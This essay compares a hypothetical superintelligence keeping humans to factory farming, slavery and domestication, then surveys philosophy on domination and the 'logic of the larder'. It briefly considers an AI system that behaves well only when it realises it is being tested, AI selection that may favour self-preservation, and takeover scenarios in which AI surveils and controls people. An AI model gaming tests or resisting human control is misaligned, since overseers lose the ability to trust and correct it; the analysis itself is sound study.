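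Most farmed land animals live in intensive systems. The Sentience Institute, an American think tank, estimated in 2019 that 74 per cent of the world's farmed land animals were in factory farms, or over 90 per cent of all farmed animals if fish are included. For the United States, it put the share of land animals at about 99 per cent. No global register of farming methods exists, so the worldwide figures are extrapolations, and a different definition of a factory farm would change them. Most farmed land animals are chickens, and the shares would be lower if each species counted equally, because many cattle and sheep spend at least part of their lives on pasture.

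### When the keeper wants skill

Hens and broilers produce eggs and meat without having to cooperate. Much of what a superintelligence might want from people would be work, and people can deliberately work badly. Human slavery is therefore closer evidence on this point than poultry farming, because slave owners kept people for use and had to get them to work.

In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), the economist Stefano Fenoaltea built a model to explain why owners treated some enslaved people much more harshly than others. An owner could get work out of someone through close supervision and the threat of pain, or through rewards such as money, better conditions and eventual freedom. Fenoaltea predicted that owners would rely on pain for effort-intensive work, such as hauling ore, and on rewards for care-intensive work, such as tending a vine.

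One reason is that fear puts the body into a state of high arousal, which helps with simple physical exertion but interferes with delicate work. The other is that delicate work is harder to supervise. An overseer can easily see whether a man is carrying his load, but not whether he is pruning as well as he could. A resentful worker can also ruin something valuable, and the owner may not find out until much later.

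Mining is a good test because one mine can involve both work that takes strength and work that takes care. At Potosí, a silver mine in what is now Bolivia, forced labourers did the carrying and grinding, while the skilled men who cut the ore from the seam were free. Fenoaltea also counts the Chocó region of Colombia in his favour. Owners there freed many of their slave miners, which seems to break the rule, but these miners were recovering gold from loose deposits, which took more care than strength.

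He also compared how much damage workers could do. On farms in the American South, the buildings, animals, tools and other property that enslaved people could easily harm were worth about $200 per slave, a quarter of an average slave's market price. In a Roman vineyard, one worker could tend vines that had cost about five times his own price to plant. Even if each worker had four dependants who did no work on the vines, the planting cost per slave was about equal to the price of an ordinary worker. Columella, a Roman writer on farming, advised vineyard owners to find an overseer who could manage people without cruelty, and to let slaves rest in the infirmary even if they were only pretending to be ill.

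Freedom was one of the largest rewards an owner could offer, and Roman owners offered it much more often than American owners did. Going by Fenoaltea's sources, Roman owners in the first century BC freed at least 16,000 of their three to four million slaves a year, about 0.4 to 0.5 per cent. The American rate in the 1850s was about 0.06 per cent. In *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire*, Temin (2001) likewise argues that the prospect of freedom gave Roman slaves a reason to cooperate with their owners.

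This comparison is weaker evidence than the mines. Southern states restricted the freeing of slaves by law, and American slavery rested on a racial doctrine that had no Roman equivalent, so differences in the work cannot explain the whole gap. Some generous owners were also not maximising profit. John McDonogh, who ran a brickmaking and building business in Louisiana, turned down $5,000 for a skilled slave while letting the man buy his own freedom for $600. Fenoaltea thought this looked more like philanthropy than business.

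Rewarding slaves did not amount to treating them well, either. Household slaves did work that required trust, and in Fenoaltea's model owners had reason to reward them, but living close to an owner exposed them to sexual abuse. A reward also only has to be large enough to get the work done. The model explains why some owners whipped their slaves less and freed more of them, but the enslaved had no say in whether they were whipped or freed.

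### Which human uses would resemble the hen's

Fenoaltea's distinction could also apply to a superintelligence that kept people for use. People would be closest to the hen's position if the keeper wanted something their bodies supplied regardless of their mood, such as tissue, biological measurements or the symmetrical bodies imagined in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The keeper would feed them and treat illnesses that spoiled the product, but it would have no reason to give them company, variety or freedom of movement unless the lack of these made the product worse.

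People kept for heavy, simple labour that is easy to check would be more like the ore carriers of Potosí. The keeper would need them strong and awake, and could use threats to get effort from them.

The people in the valued craftsman's position would be those whose work required judgement that the keeper lacked, such as finding an unexpected fault in delicate machinery or having original ideas. On McInerney's curve, point B would be much further to the right for these people than for a hen. Sleep, health, friendship and some control over their own time might raise their output, so even an indifferent keeper would provide them. This is the best case for Butler's view that need leads to kindness, but it applies only to some kinds of work, and only as long as the keeper has no better way to get the work done.

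The argument also depends on the keeper's inability to see everything. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) argues in *Slavery and Information* that masters had to reward slaves in occupations where the slave knew much more than the master about how the work was going. A superintelligence might remove that advantage in knowledge by putting sensors on every tool and using a good model of what a competent person would do next. It could then notice a careless cut at once and catch sabotage before any damage was done, so it would not have to reward people for honesty.

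Even with perfect monitoring, fear would still affect how people work. A frightened surgeon's hands shake, so a keeper that wanted steady hands would do better with calm people. Extracting ideas by force would be even harder. A keeper can see that someone has proposed nothing, but unless it can also read thoughts, it may not be able to tell whether the person had anything to propose.

However, a keeper that needed calm people could get them without treating them well. It could drug them or breed them for placidity, as farmers breed animals that are easier to handle. It could also find rewards that motivated people strongly but took almost no resources to provide, such as addictive entertainment. It is hard to say whether these people would be living well, and the keeper would have no reason to find out.

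A superintelligence could also change the work so that it needed less skill. Under AI-directed human labour, an AI system might watch through a worker's headset and tell them which bolts to turn, how far and in what order. The worker would still be repairing a complicated machine, but the AI system would supply most of the judgement. The worker would need only good eyesight, steady hands and the ability to follow instructions, so the AI system could replace them at short notice. An electrician once too valuable to mistreat could then have no more bargaining power than an unskilled worker.

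## Who controls breeding, movement and death, and who protects the animals

People with no bargaining power have to accept whatever their keeper arranges for them. Farmed animals are in this position from before birth until slaughter. Their protections come from people who care about them and have enough power to restrain farmers.

### What the keeper decides

On most large dairy farms, the farmer or an adviser picks a bull from a catalogue and a technician artificially inseminates the cow. Staff usually take the calf away within hours or days of birth, because the farm sells the milk it would have drunk. The farmer also decides what the cow eats, how much room she has, which animals she lives with and whether she ever goes outdoors.

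Other animals lose much the same choices. Commercial hatcheries hatch chicks in incubators, so the chicks never meet a hen. Piglets left with their mothers suckle for about three months, but farms usually take piglets away at three to four weeks so the sow can become pregnant again sooner. Egg producers use lamps to extend the daylight in winter because hens lay more when days are longer.

Farmers who keep old breeds often interfere less. *Characterisation of the Utrerana Chicken Breed Farms in Spain*, a survey of farms that keep a traditional Spanish breed, found that only one farmer used artificial light to get more eggs, and 48 per cent let hens hatch chicks themselves. Sheep on a hillside choose where to graze, but the farmer still decides which ram joins the flock and when the lambs leave it.

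The keeper also decides when an animal dies, often for reasons unrelated to its condition. Male calves from dairy herds are worth so little that British farmers send some to slaughter at about a week old to save the cost of rearing them, according to *Demographics of cattle movements in the United Kingdom*. In March 1996, after an epidemic of BSE, a cattle disease that can infect people who eat beef, the British government banned the use of cattle over thirty months old for human food. Deaths at thirty months then rose sharply, although a healthy cow is still young at that age.

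### Age at slaughter and natural lifespan

Farmers usually keep fast-growing broilers for 28 to 42 days, according to *Welfare of broilers on farm*. In a *Survey of Flemish Poultry Farmers*, brown laying hens went to slaughter at about 85 weeks on average and white hens at about 90 weeks. Pigs raised for meat usually live for about six months. For dairy cows, *Bovine telomere dynamics and the association between telomere length and productive lifespan* gives an average of 1,477 days, or about four years, among 244 culled animals.

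Figures for how long these animals could live are harder to find. The animal welfare charity Four Paws complains in *the life expectancy of farm animals* that farming textbooks give the best age for slaughter but rarely the natural life expectancy. *Assessment of Longevity and Lifetime Productivity of Local Cattle Breeds* puts the figure for cattle at about 20 years. Scherer, Tomasik and colleagues (2017), in *Framework for integrating animal welfare into life cycle sustainability assessment*, give a maximum of 15 years for pigs. The Spanish hens, which lived 49 months on average and up to eight years, are a rough guide for chickens.

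| Animal | Usual age at slaughter | Possible lifespan | Share of possible lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler | 4–6 weeks | 8 years | about 1% |
| Pig raised for meat | about 6 months | 15 years | about 3% |
| Laying hen | 85–90 weeks | 8 years | about 21% |
| Dairy cow | about 4 years | 20 years | about 20% |

Few animals would reach these ages even if nobody slaughtered them, and a modern broiler is especially unlikely to reach eight years. Four Paws notes that the limbs and organs of meat breeds struggle to support their weight beyond slaughter age, so breeding for output has already shortened the bird's potential lifespan.

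Wild animals also tend to die young. Scherer and colleagues report that wild buffalo can live for more than 20 years but average 4.3 to 6.3 years, and that warthogs average less than three. These averages include many animals that die soon after birth, but they suggest that being kept doesn't always shorten an animal's life, since a dairy cow may live about as long as a wild relative.

The keeper changes the reason an animal's life ends. *A short life on the farm* (Hoffman and Valencak, 2020) points out that farmers cull livestock once their production declines. Most of the 244 dairy cows left the herd because of infertility, udder infections or lameness. A farmer compares the cost of treating a cow with the cost of a younger one, and a superintelligence that wanted only work from people could make the same comparison when they grew old or ill.

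### Three routes into domestication

The first people to live alongside the ancestors of farm animals did not set out to gain this much control. In *Pathways to Animal Domestication* (2012), the American archaeologist Melinda Zeder identified three pathways by which species came into human care. Larson and Fuller describe these pathways and apply them to 32 species in *The Evolution of Animal Domestication* (2014).

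Sheep, goats and cattle followed the prey pathway to domestication. People hunted them, in some places until they became scarce, and then began to manage the remaining herds. By about 10,000 years ago, people in the Fertile Crescent were killing mainly young males and letting females live to breed. They probably wanted only a steadier supply of meat, but each step gave them more control over what the animals ate and how they reproduced.

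Horses, donkeys and camels followed the directed pathway. People who already had domestic animals captured wild ones to domesticate them, mainly for transport. Some species, including zebras, never adapted.

Dogs, cats and chickens followed the commensal pathway, on which dependence came before control. Wild animals moved into human surroundings to eat scraps, crop waste or the mice in grain stores. The least fearful animals did best there and left the most young, so over many generations the population came to suit life near people. Only then could people confine the animals and choose their mates. (Dogs are a disputed case. *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?* treats the idea that scavenging wolves domesticated themselves as the dominant account, but a rival holds that people adopted wolves.)

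Humans could become dependent on AI systems in a similar way, without either side planning it. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* presents this as a more likely danger than extinction. It describes a future in which people rely on AI for work, teaching, medicine and transport so heavily that no government could switch it off, just as cities now struggle to remove motorways that damaged neighbourhoods, because too many drivers depend on them.

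No measurements support this prediction, and dependence is not the same as captivity. People depend on the electricity grid, but its operators don't control who has children. The early history of dogs and chickens supports the narrower conclusion that a population is easier to control once it can no longer feed itself, if somebody later wants to control it.

### Breeding foxes for tameness

A keeper can also breed animals that accept being controlled. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, selecting them only for tameness. He wanted to know whether this would also produce the floppy ears, patchy coats and other physical traits that many domestic animals share. His colleague Lyudmila Trut continued the work after he died in 1985.

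*Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes how Belyaev selected foxes. He started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Once a month, starting when the pups were one month old, an experimenter offered each one food by hand and tried to stroke it. When the foxes were seven or eight months old, the team put those that fled or bit in Class III, those that tolerated handling in Class II, and those that wagged their tails and whined at people in Class I.

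The team let only the tamest foxes breed. In later years these were at most 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. The team did not train the foxes and allowed them only brief contact with people, so that any change in behaviour across the generations would be inherited.

By the sixth generation, some pups were whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters, so the team added a higher class, the "domesticated elite". These foxes made up 2 per cent of that generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut puts their share at 18 per cent in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth and 70 to 80 per cent by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations.

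*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) objects that the experiment began with animals that farming had already changed. The foxes descended from a population that fur farmers in eastern Canada had bred in captivity since the late 1800s, selecting for behaviour as well as fur. A 1922 photograph shows Leo Frank, who promoted the Canadian fur trade, holding a farm fox in his arms. In 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to start a fur industry in Russia.

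Several physical traits that Belyaev's team linked to tameness, including white patches, had already appeared on the Canadian farms. Lord and colleagues add that the experimental population was small enough for such traits to become more common by chance.

Other researchers disagree about how much this objection matters. In the few skulls measured for *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, wild foxes differed more from both the tame and the unselected farm foxes than those two groups differed from each other, which supports the objection. But according to *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, Zeder has replied that finding the traits in foxes already living on farms cannot rule out domestication as their cause.

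Lord and colleagues' objection is mostly about ears, tails and coats. They accept that the selected foxes inherited differences in social development, which is the result that bears on control. The objection does affect estimates of how quickly such a change could happen, because Belyaev chose among foxes that already varied in friendliness. Trut herself wrote that the founders were tamer than wild foxes. When her team caught 50 wild river otters, only eight contributed to the next generation.

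A superintelligence that tried to make people docile by breeding alone would need a long time. Ten human generations take about 250 years, and 35 take nearly 900. Drugs or genetic engineering might be much faster.

Foxes that enjoy human company may suffer less in captivity than foxes that fear people. But most of the tame foxes still spent their lives in cages, and the team chose the few that would breed.

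### Why kindness does not restore control

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if humans were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that this would be a disaster for human freedom even if the owners were kind.

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, bases his argument on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that regards people as free only if they have no master. He adopts the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests, even if it never interferes. For example, a dog may be free to roam the house, but only as long as its owner allows it.

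A government can interfere in people's lives without dominating them if they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Sparrow thinks a superintelligence could not meet this condition. It might consult people about everything and usually do what they asked, but they could not stop it if it decided otherwise. He expects people in this position to flatter the AI and struggle to make plans, because they would always be wondering how it would react.

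Sparrow argues that building an AI that never wants to harm people would still leave them at its mercy, since it could harm them if it wanted to. He allows that people might remain free if the AI were designed so that it could never want to harm them, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous if its idea of human interests turned out to be wrong.

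Others may think that a reliably benevolent ruler is worth accepting. People value other things besides freedom, and someone with a fatal disease might reasonably give up some independence for a cure. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have argued, against Pettit, that power over someone reduces their freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. On that view, an AI almost certain never to interfere would take away very little freedom. Sparrow concedes that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he thinks they should see this as a threat rather than a promise.

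The case for accepting such a ruler is reasonable if people can be sure of its benevolence before they give up power. If they were mistaken, they could not take the power back.

Sparrow and his opponents also discuss a ruler that cares about people. A keeper that wanted only what people produce would take the same control over them, without the kindness that might make up for it.

### Who protects farmed animals

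In 1964 the British campaigner Ruth Harrison published *Animal Machines*, a book about conditions on intensive farms. The public reaction led the British government to set up a committee, which concluded the following year that a farm animal should at least have enough room to stand up, lie down, turn around, groom itself and stretch its limbs.

The European Union passed a law in 1999 that banned barren battery cages from 2012. Farmers could still use "enriched" cages if these gave each hen a nest, a perch, some litter to scratch in and 750 square centimetres of space, slightly more than the area of a sheet of A4 paper.

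About 1.4 million people later signed a petition, *End the Cage Age*, asking the EU to ban cages for farm animals. In 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023, but missed that deadline. It held another public consultation in late 2025 and at that point aimed to propose new rules by the end of 2026. Roughly two in five hens in the EU were still in cages in the mid-2020s. In the *Survey of Flemish Poultry Farmers*, 37 per cent of the egg farmers used cages.

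The United States has no federal law on how much space a laying hen must have, and its Department of Agriculture does not apply the federal law on humane slaughter to poultry. Some states have gone further. In 2018 about 63 per cent of voters in California approved Proposition 12, which sets minimum space for hens, breeding pigs and calves raised for veal. Since 2022 it has required hens to be cage-free. It also bans the sale in California of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in conditions that don't meet these standards, even if the farm is in another state.

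Pork producers challenged Proposition 12, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in May 2023. In July 2025 the federal government sued California, arguing that federal law on eggs overrides the state's rules. Some members of Congress have proposed bills to stop states from imposing such standards on farmers in other states. In 2025, slightly more than half of American laying hens were still in cages.

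Hens gained space in both places because people who disliked the cages could vote, petition and make laws. The change also cost shoppers little and left farmers in charge of breeding and slaughter. Congress or a court could remove the protections, and the hens could not stop them.

### Who would play this part for humans

Humans can protect themselves as long as they control governments, courts and armies. If they lost that control, they would need help from whoever gained it, as hens needed help from voters.

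The most likely protectors would be AI systems that cared about people. If power were divided among many AI systems, those that cared might stop the others from mistreating humans, especially if decent treatment took few resources. They would need enough influence to enforce this. An AI that sympathised with people but had no say over how they were kept would be like a shopper who feels sorry for hens but cannot change the laws on how farms keep them.

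This kind of protection depends on disagreement among the keepers. Californians and pork producers wanted different things, so campaigners could build a majority. A single superintelligence with one set of goals might have no comparable opposition within it. Many copies of the same system might not help either, because they could all be equally indifferent to people.

Any legal protections humans wrote before losing power would work only if someone could enforce them. European farmers gave up battery cages because inspectors and courts could penalise them. Enforcing protections for humans against a superintelligence would again require an AI that wants to enforce them, or a group of AI systems that can hold one another to the rules.

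Even an AI that succeeded in protecting people might give them less than they wanted. The voters who gave hens more space did not give the hens control over their lives, and a protective AI might likewise keep humans comfortable without letting them make any important decisions.

### Whether speech and refusal would protect people

People can say what they want, plan together and refuse to work. Animals also resist by kicking, biting or running away, but they cannot organise a strike or ask for a change in the law.

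The history of slavery is evidence that the ability to speak and organise matters. Formerly enslaved writers such as Olaudah Equiano and Frederick Douglass helped turn public opinion against slavery. In what is now Haiti, enslaved people rose up in 1791, defeated the armies sent against them and founded an independent state in 1804. But slavery in the Americas had lasted for centuries by then, even though enslaved people could speak and organise throughout.

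They also succeeded under conditions that might not apply to a superintelligence. Equiano and Douglass could appeal to politically influential readers who could be made to care, but a superintelligence might have no conscience to appeal to. The rebels in Haiti greatly outnumbered the colonists, and France could not keep enough healthy soldiers on the island to defeat them, whereas a superintelligence might have all the force it needed.

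The Mercatus Center's essay is more hopeful about resistance. It describes a scenario in which millions of people destroy computers and robots, or retreat to mountains and islands to fight a guerrilla war. But it predicts that an intelligent AI would foresee this and avoid an open attack by rewarding human supporters. If that worked, many people would side with the AI, and the rest would find it much harder to organise.

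People would lose the ability to strike, plan in secret and speak out at different times. A strike works only while AI systems need people's work and cannot quickly replace the strikers. Secret planning might fail earlier, if AI systems ran the networks people used and could recognise a plot from a few messages. People could go on speaking long after that, but it would help them only if some AI with power cared what they said.

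### Whether AI is the domesticated party

Humans currently make AI systems and decide which ones to use. The Human Progress essay *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that this makes AI, rather than humans, the domesticated party. Human Progress is a project of the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank.

The essay claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures because organisms compete to survive and reproduce. Breeders can produce the opposite, and most dogs are now friendly because breeders stopped aggressive ones from breeding. AI developers likewise decide which systems to build and release, and customers want systems that are helpful and safe. The essay concludes that AI will probably become docile and could protect people from other dangers.

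Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, disagrees, arguing that competition between companies and between armed forces amounts to natural selection and will favour selfish AI systems. Human Progress accepts that selection can act on software, but replies that people still do the selecting.

So far, people have controlled AI systems. They choose what to train a system on, supply its computers and electricity, and decide whether to release it. This control is close to the mastery over breeding, territory and food in Clutton-Brock's definition of domestication.

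It is less clear that this control will produce the character people want. The essay quotes Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Developers also select AI systems mostly by how they behave in tests. Belyaev's team could trust its test because a fox pup that feared people was unlikely to hide its fear, but an AI system that realised it was being tested might behave well only during the test.

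Selection also produces what the breeder rewards, which may not be what the breeder wants. Breeders who selected chickens for growth got lame birds too. Customers want safe AI systems, but they also pay for systems that finish difficult tasks, and a system that pushes past obstacles may finish more of them. The essay acknowledges that thousands of years of breeding have not stopped dogs from biting or cattle from fighting for their lives. It still calls for developers to make AI systems with no trace of self-preservation, though no breeder has removed that drive from animals.

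Humans could also be domesticating AI while becoming more dependent on it. Zeder (2015), in *Core questions in domestication research*, defines domestication as a mutually beneficial relationship in which both sides evolve together. Dogs changed to suit people, and people came to rely on dogs for hunting and herding. So even if people control AI today, they may not be able to manage without it later.

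The role reversal lasts only while people can decide which AI systems get built and can stop the ones they don't want. It would end if AI systems designed, tested and chose their successors without a human veto, which is roughly what Butler meant by machines developing "reproductive organs". Human Progress itself calls animals that escape and regain their autonomy feral.

That could happen quickly, because developers can replace an AI model within months, while breeding a new generation of dogs takes a year or more. It would also be harder to reverse, because people can usually trap a feral cat but might have no way to regain control of a superintelligence.

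## Whether large numbers make up for poor lives

Most farmed animals would never have been born if nobody wanted meat, milk or eggs. Some writers conclude that people who eat animals do them a favour, even though farmers confine them and send them to slaughter. The same reasoning would apply to people whom a superintelligence bred for its own use, since they too would owe it their existence.

### The logic of the larder

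Butler used this argument in his 1863 letter to The Press. He had no doubt that meat-eating had "added to the happiness of the lower animals" far more than it had taken away.

The Victorian critic Leslie Stephen wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon," since there would be no pigs if everyone were Jewish. The English vegetarian campaigner Henry Salt attacked the remark in *The Philosopher and the Pig* (1896). In *The Humanities of Diet* (1914), he called the argument "the logic of the larder," a name that is still used.

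The argument has four premises:

1. If people stopped eating animal products, farmers would stop breeding these animals, so the animals would never exist.
2. The animals' lives contain more good than bad.
3. Creating a being whose life contains more good than bad benefits that being.
4. The benefit justifies what farmers do to the animal, including killing it.

It would follow that vegetarians, if they got their way, would deprive billions of animals of a life worth having.

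Farmers would breed far fewer animals if nobody bought the products. But farms occupy land where wild animals could live, so less farming would not necessarily reduce the total number of animals. Whether farmed animals have good lives depends on the species and the farm. The other two premises are ethical claims, and most of the philosophical dispute is about them.

### Salt's reply

Salt argued in *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (1923) that comparing existence with non-existence makes no sense. An existing animal can be happy or unhappy, but "of non-existence we can predicate nothing". If nobody breeds an animal, there is no animal to be disappointed. A farmer therefore can't claim gratitude from a pig for its life, or justify slaughtering it as part of a bargain, because the pig never agreed to one.

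Salt also thought the argument would excuse almost anything. In an 1883 House of Commons debate on pigeon-shooting, Sir Herbert Maxwell claimed that a "blue rock" pigeon would rather live and face the guns than not live at all. W. E. Forster replied that Parliament had to consider a blue rock that existed, not one that didn't exist yet. Fox-hunters used the same defence as Maxwell, and so did scientists who bred guinea pigs for experiments.

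Robison-Greene (2022), in *Meat Replacements and the Logic of the Larder*, points out that the argument that farmed animals benefit because they would not otherwise exist would even excuse breeding people for slavery. A defender of meat-eating can answer that humans are different because they understand death and plan for the future. A superintelligence could not use that answer to justify keeping humans.

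The American philosopher Jeff McMahan agrees with part of Salt's reply. In *Eating animals the nice way* (2008), he explains that "better for" and "worse for" compare two conditions of the same individual. Never existing is not a condition an individual can be in, so existence cannot be better or worse for an animal than never having existed. Salt is therefore right that an unbred pig loses nothing. But a life can still be good or bad for the animal that lives it, so a contented pig may get something good from its life.

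If, as Salt argues, existence and non-existence cannot be compared, then even a life of constant agony is no worse for an animal than never existing. Yet almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to create an animal that would live like this. McMahan notes that people see a strong reason not to create miserable beings but little or no reason to create happy ones, and he knows of no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

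In *Duty and the Beast* (2019), the philosopher Andy Lamey defends the principle that an outcome can be morally good only if failing to bring it about would be bad for someone. If a farmer decides not to breed a contented pig, that is bad for nobody, so breeding it is not a good deed, but breeding a miserable pig is bad for the pig, so not breeding it would be good. Many people find it hard to accept another implication of the principle, which is that if everyone now alive freely chose to have no children and lived happily to the end, nothing morally good would be lost with the future of humanity.

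### Raising animals well and then killing them

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, accepted the logic of the larder for farms that treat their animals well. In his essay "Why I Am Only a Demi-Vegetarian" (1993), he argued that a happy life, even a short one, is better for an animal than no life. Hare was a utilitarian and judged actions by how much welfare they produce. If a farmer painlessly kills a contented animal and replaces it with another, the amount of welfare stays about the same, and the farmer can afford to go on breeding contented animals.

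The Australian philosopher Peter Singer argues in *Taking Life* (2011), a text on the National Humanities Center's website, that even if one happy animal can replace another, this does not justify most modern farming. Animals in factory farms, he says, seem to have lives that are more of a burden to them than a benefit.

Hare's defence also requires people to think about animals in two ways. He held that people should follow simple moral rules in daily life and calculate welfare only in moments of careful reflection. A good farmer would treat each cow with respect, even though the farm is justified by a calculation in which the cow is replaceable. The philosopher Nicolas Delon argues that nobody can keep these attitudes separate, and that Hare's own theory better supports alternatives to animal farming.

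McMahan objects to the killing. He imagines farms where the animals are well fed, safe from predators and free to follow their instincts until a painless death, and he accepts that such farms would on the whole be good for the animals. But by the time of slaughter, the animal already exists and has an interest in staying alive. If its body would provide one meal each for twenty people, each person would gain a few minutes of slightly greater pleasure than a meal without meat would give. The animal would lose several years of its own meals and everything else it enjoys.

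McMahan allows that an animal's future counts for less than a person's, because an animal has few plans and a weaker psychological connection to its later self. He still thinks the animal loses more by being killed than people gain by eating it. He also argues that the farmer cannot justify killing the animal by having given it life, since parents could then justify killing their children in the same way.

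Hare's defenders might reply that the practice should be judged as a whole. McMahan answers that a good overall policy does not justify each act within it, and he uses nuclear deterrence as an example. A government might be justified in threatening to annihilate an enemy if the threat was likely to prevent an attack. But if the enemy attacked anyway, carrying out the threat would kill millions of people and achieve nothing. Similarly, the farmer needs a reason to kill an animal that holds at the time of the killing.

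He then applies the logic of the larder to people by imagining a society that strictly limits births but allows some extra children, on condition that doctors will painlessly kill them at fifty and transplant their organs. These people would have lives well worth living and would not otherwise have existed. The practice would still clearly be wrong, because a person has a right not to be killed, whatever reason others had for creating them.

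In another version, the extra people carry genes that make them die in good health at fifty, so nobody has to kill them. McMahan thinks this would also be wrong, although he has trouble saying why. The reason may be that the society could have created people without the defect, or that it deliberately made some of its members worse off than the rest. A superintelligence could similarly engineer workers to die when their output began to fall.

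McMahan also argues that anyone who creates a dependent being probably takes on a duty to look after it. If he is right, a superintelligence that bred people who couldn't survive alone would still owe them care after they stopped being useful. But a superintelligence interested only in their output would ignore that duty.

### The threshold of a life worth living

These arguments apply only to beings with lives worth living, meaning lives in which the good outweighs the bad for the one who lives them. The Farm Animal Welfare Council, which advised the British government, proposed that every farm animal should have at least a life worth living from its own point of view, and that a growing number should have a "good life" (FAWC, 2009).

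A life just above the threshold can contain a great deal of pain, as long as it contains slightly more of whatever is good for the animal. It can also be very short. In a later report, *Education communication and knowledge application in relation to farm animal welfare*, the council noted that its definition of welfare put no explicit moral value on a longer life. It said that some people think a healthy animal loses out by dying early, while others think the animal loses little because it can hardly imagine the future. Only the first view could be true of humans, who spend years working towards goals that an early death would stop them from reaching.

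Few researchers have tried to say which farmed animals are above the threshold. In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), the American agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk scored farm animals in the United States on a scale from −10 to 10. A negative score means that the animal would be better off dead. Knutsson (2013), a Swedish researcher, reproduced the scores and asked Norwood how he had arrived at them.

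| Product | Animal raised for the product | Its breeding parents |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | 6 | 8 |
| Milk | 4 | not given |
| Pork from pigs with shelter and pasture | 4 | 4 |
| Chicken meat | 3 | −4 |
| Eggs, cage-free | 2 | 3 |
| Pork, conventional | −2 | −7 |
| Eggs, caged | −8 | 3 |
| Veal | −8 | not given |

The scores are Norwood's own, and he told Knutsson they were "little more than judgment calls". He tried to estimate an animal's average feelings over its whole life. Slaughter hardly affected the scores because it is brief, but hunger greatly lowered the score for chickens kept for breeding. The book gives those birds −7 instead of −4 in one place, which Norwood said was a mistake, one of many in the book.

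Others are more pessimistic. The essayist Brian Tomasik (2009), in *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*, praises much of a draft of the book but calls Norwood's view of the average farmed animal's welfare far too optimistic.

The score for meat chickens matters most, because they make up the great majority of the land animals that people slaughter. If Norwood's score of 3 is right, most of these animals have lives worth living, but if the true score is −1, most do not, and the logic of the larder fails for the most common kind of farming. The Welfare Footprint Institute's estimates of hours in pain can't show whether the chickens' lives are worth living, because they leave out pleasure.

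### Comparing three human futures

The invented example below shows how much depends on how one combines the number of people with their welfare. Each figure is one person's welfare over a whole life, and zero marks a life in which the good and the bad exactly balance. Nobody would live in more than one of the three futures.

| Number of people | Welfare of each | Total welfare | Average welfare |
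|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | +5 | +40 billion | +5 |
| 80 billion | +1 | +80 billion | +1 |
| 80 billion | −1 | −80 billion | −1 |

On the total view, the best future is the one with the largest sum of welfare, so 80 billion people with a welfare of +1 each rank first, 8 billion at +5 second and 80 billion at −1 last. The average view divides that sum by the number of people, which moves the 8 billion at +5 to first place and the 80 billion at +1 to second, with the 80 billion at −1 still last.

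If only harm to particular people counts, however, neither of the two futures with positive scores is better than the other, because nobody in either one has a bad life or is worse off than they would otherwise have been. If harm always means making someone worse off than they would have been, even the people in the future at −1 are not harmed, since they would otherwise not have existed. Most people would reject that result. They can avoid it by also counting a life that is bad for the person living it as a harm, which makes the future at −1 the worst of the three.

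The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known objection to the total view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The total view implies that for any large population, however well off, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. For example, eight billion people at +5 have a total of 40 billion, so more than 400 billion people at +0.1 would be better, as would more than 4 trillion at +0.01.

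Some philosophers accept that a large enough number of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of very good lives. They argue that people who reject this conclusion are bad at imagining very large numbers, or picture a life barely worth living as worse than it is. In 2021 more than two dozen philosophers and economists published a joint statement saying that a theory can be adequate even if it leads to this conclusion.

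The average view avoids Parfit's conclusion but has strange results of its own. If 80 billion people at −1 were joined by another 80 billion at −0.5, the average would rise to −0.75. On the average view, this would be an improvement, even though every added person has a bad life.

Even someone who accepts the total view has reason to worry about a keeper interested only in output. Such a keeper would crowd people more tightly whenever that raised output, whether their lives fell to +0.5 or to −1. Suppose 80 billion kept people have a three in four chance of ending up at +1 and a one in four chance of ending up at −1. Their expected total welfare is then 40 billion, the same as that of 8 billion people at +5. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected total is zero.

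### Whether being kept is better than extinction

If humans died out, the total welfare of later generations would be zero. The table compares this with the two futures of 80 billion people, leaving aside for now what happens to the people alive at the time.

| View | 80 billion at +1 | 80 billion at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | better than extinction | worse |
| Average, if an empty world counts as zero | better | worse |
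| Harm to particular people, counting bad lives as harm | neither better nor worse | worse |
| Critical level of +2 | worse | worse |

The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed the critical-level view to avoid the repugnant conclusion. On this view, a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some positive level. If that level is +2, a person at +1 counts as −1, and 80 billion such people count as −80 billion. A future with those 80 billion people is then worse than extinction, even though all of them have lives worth living. It is also as bad as a future with 10 billion people at −6, which is hard to accept.

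Views that give extra weight to suffering could also favour extinction over a future with positive average welfare, since such a future can still contain many bad lives. For example, 80 billion people with an average welfare of +1 might consist of 40 billion at +6 and 40 billion at −4. On the total view, this is as good as any other future with a sum of +80 billion. If suffering counts double, the total is −80 billion, and extinction would be better.

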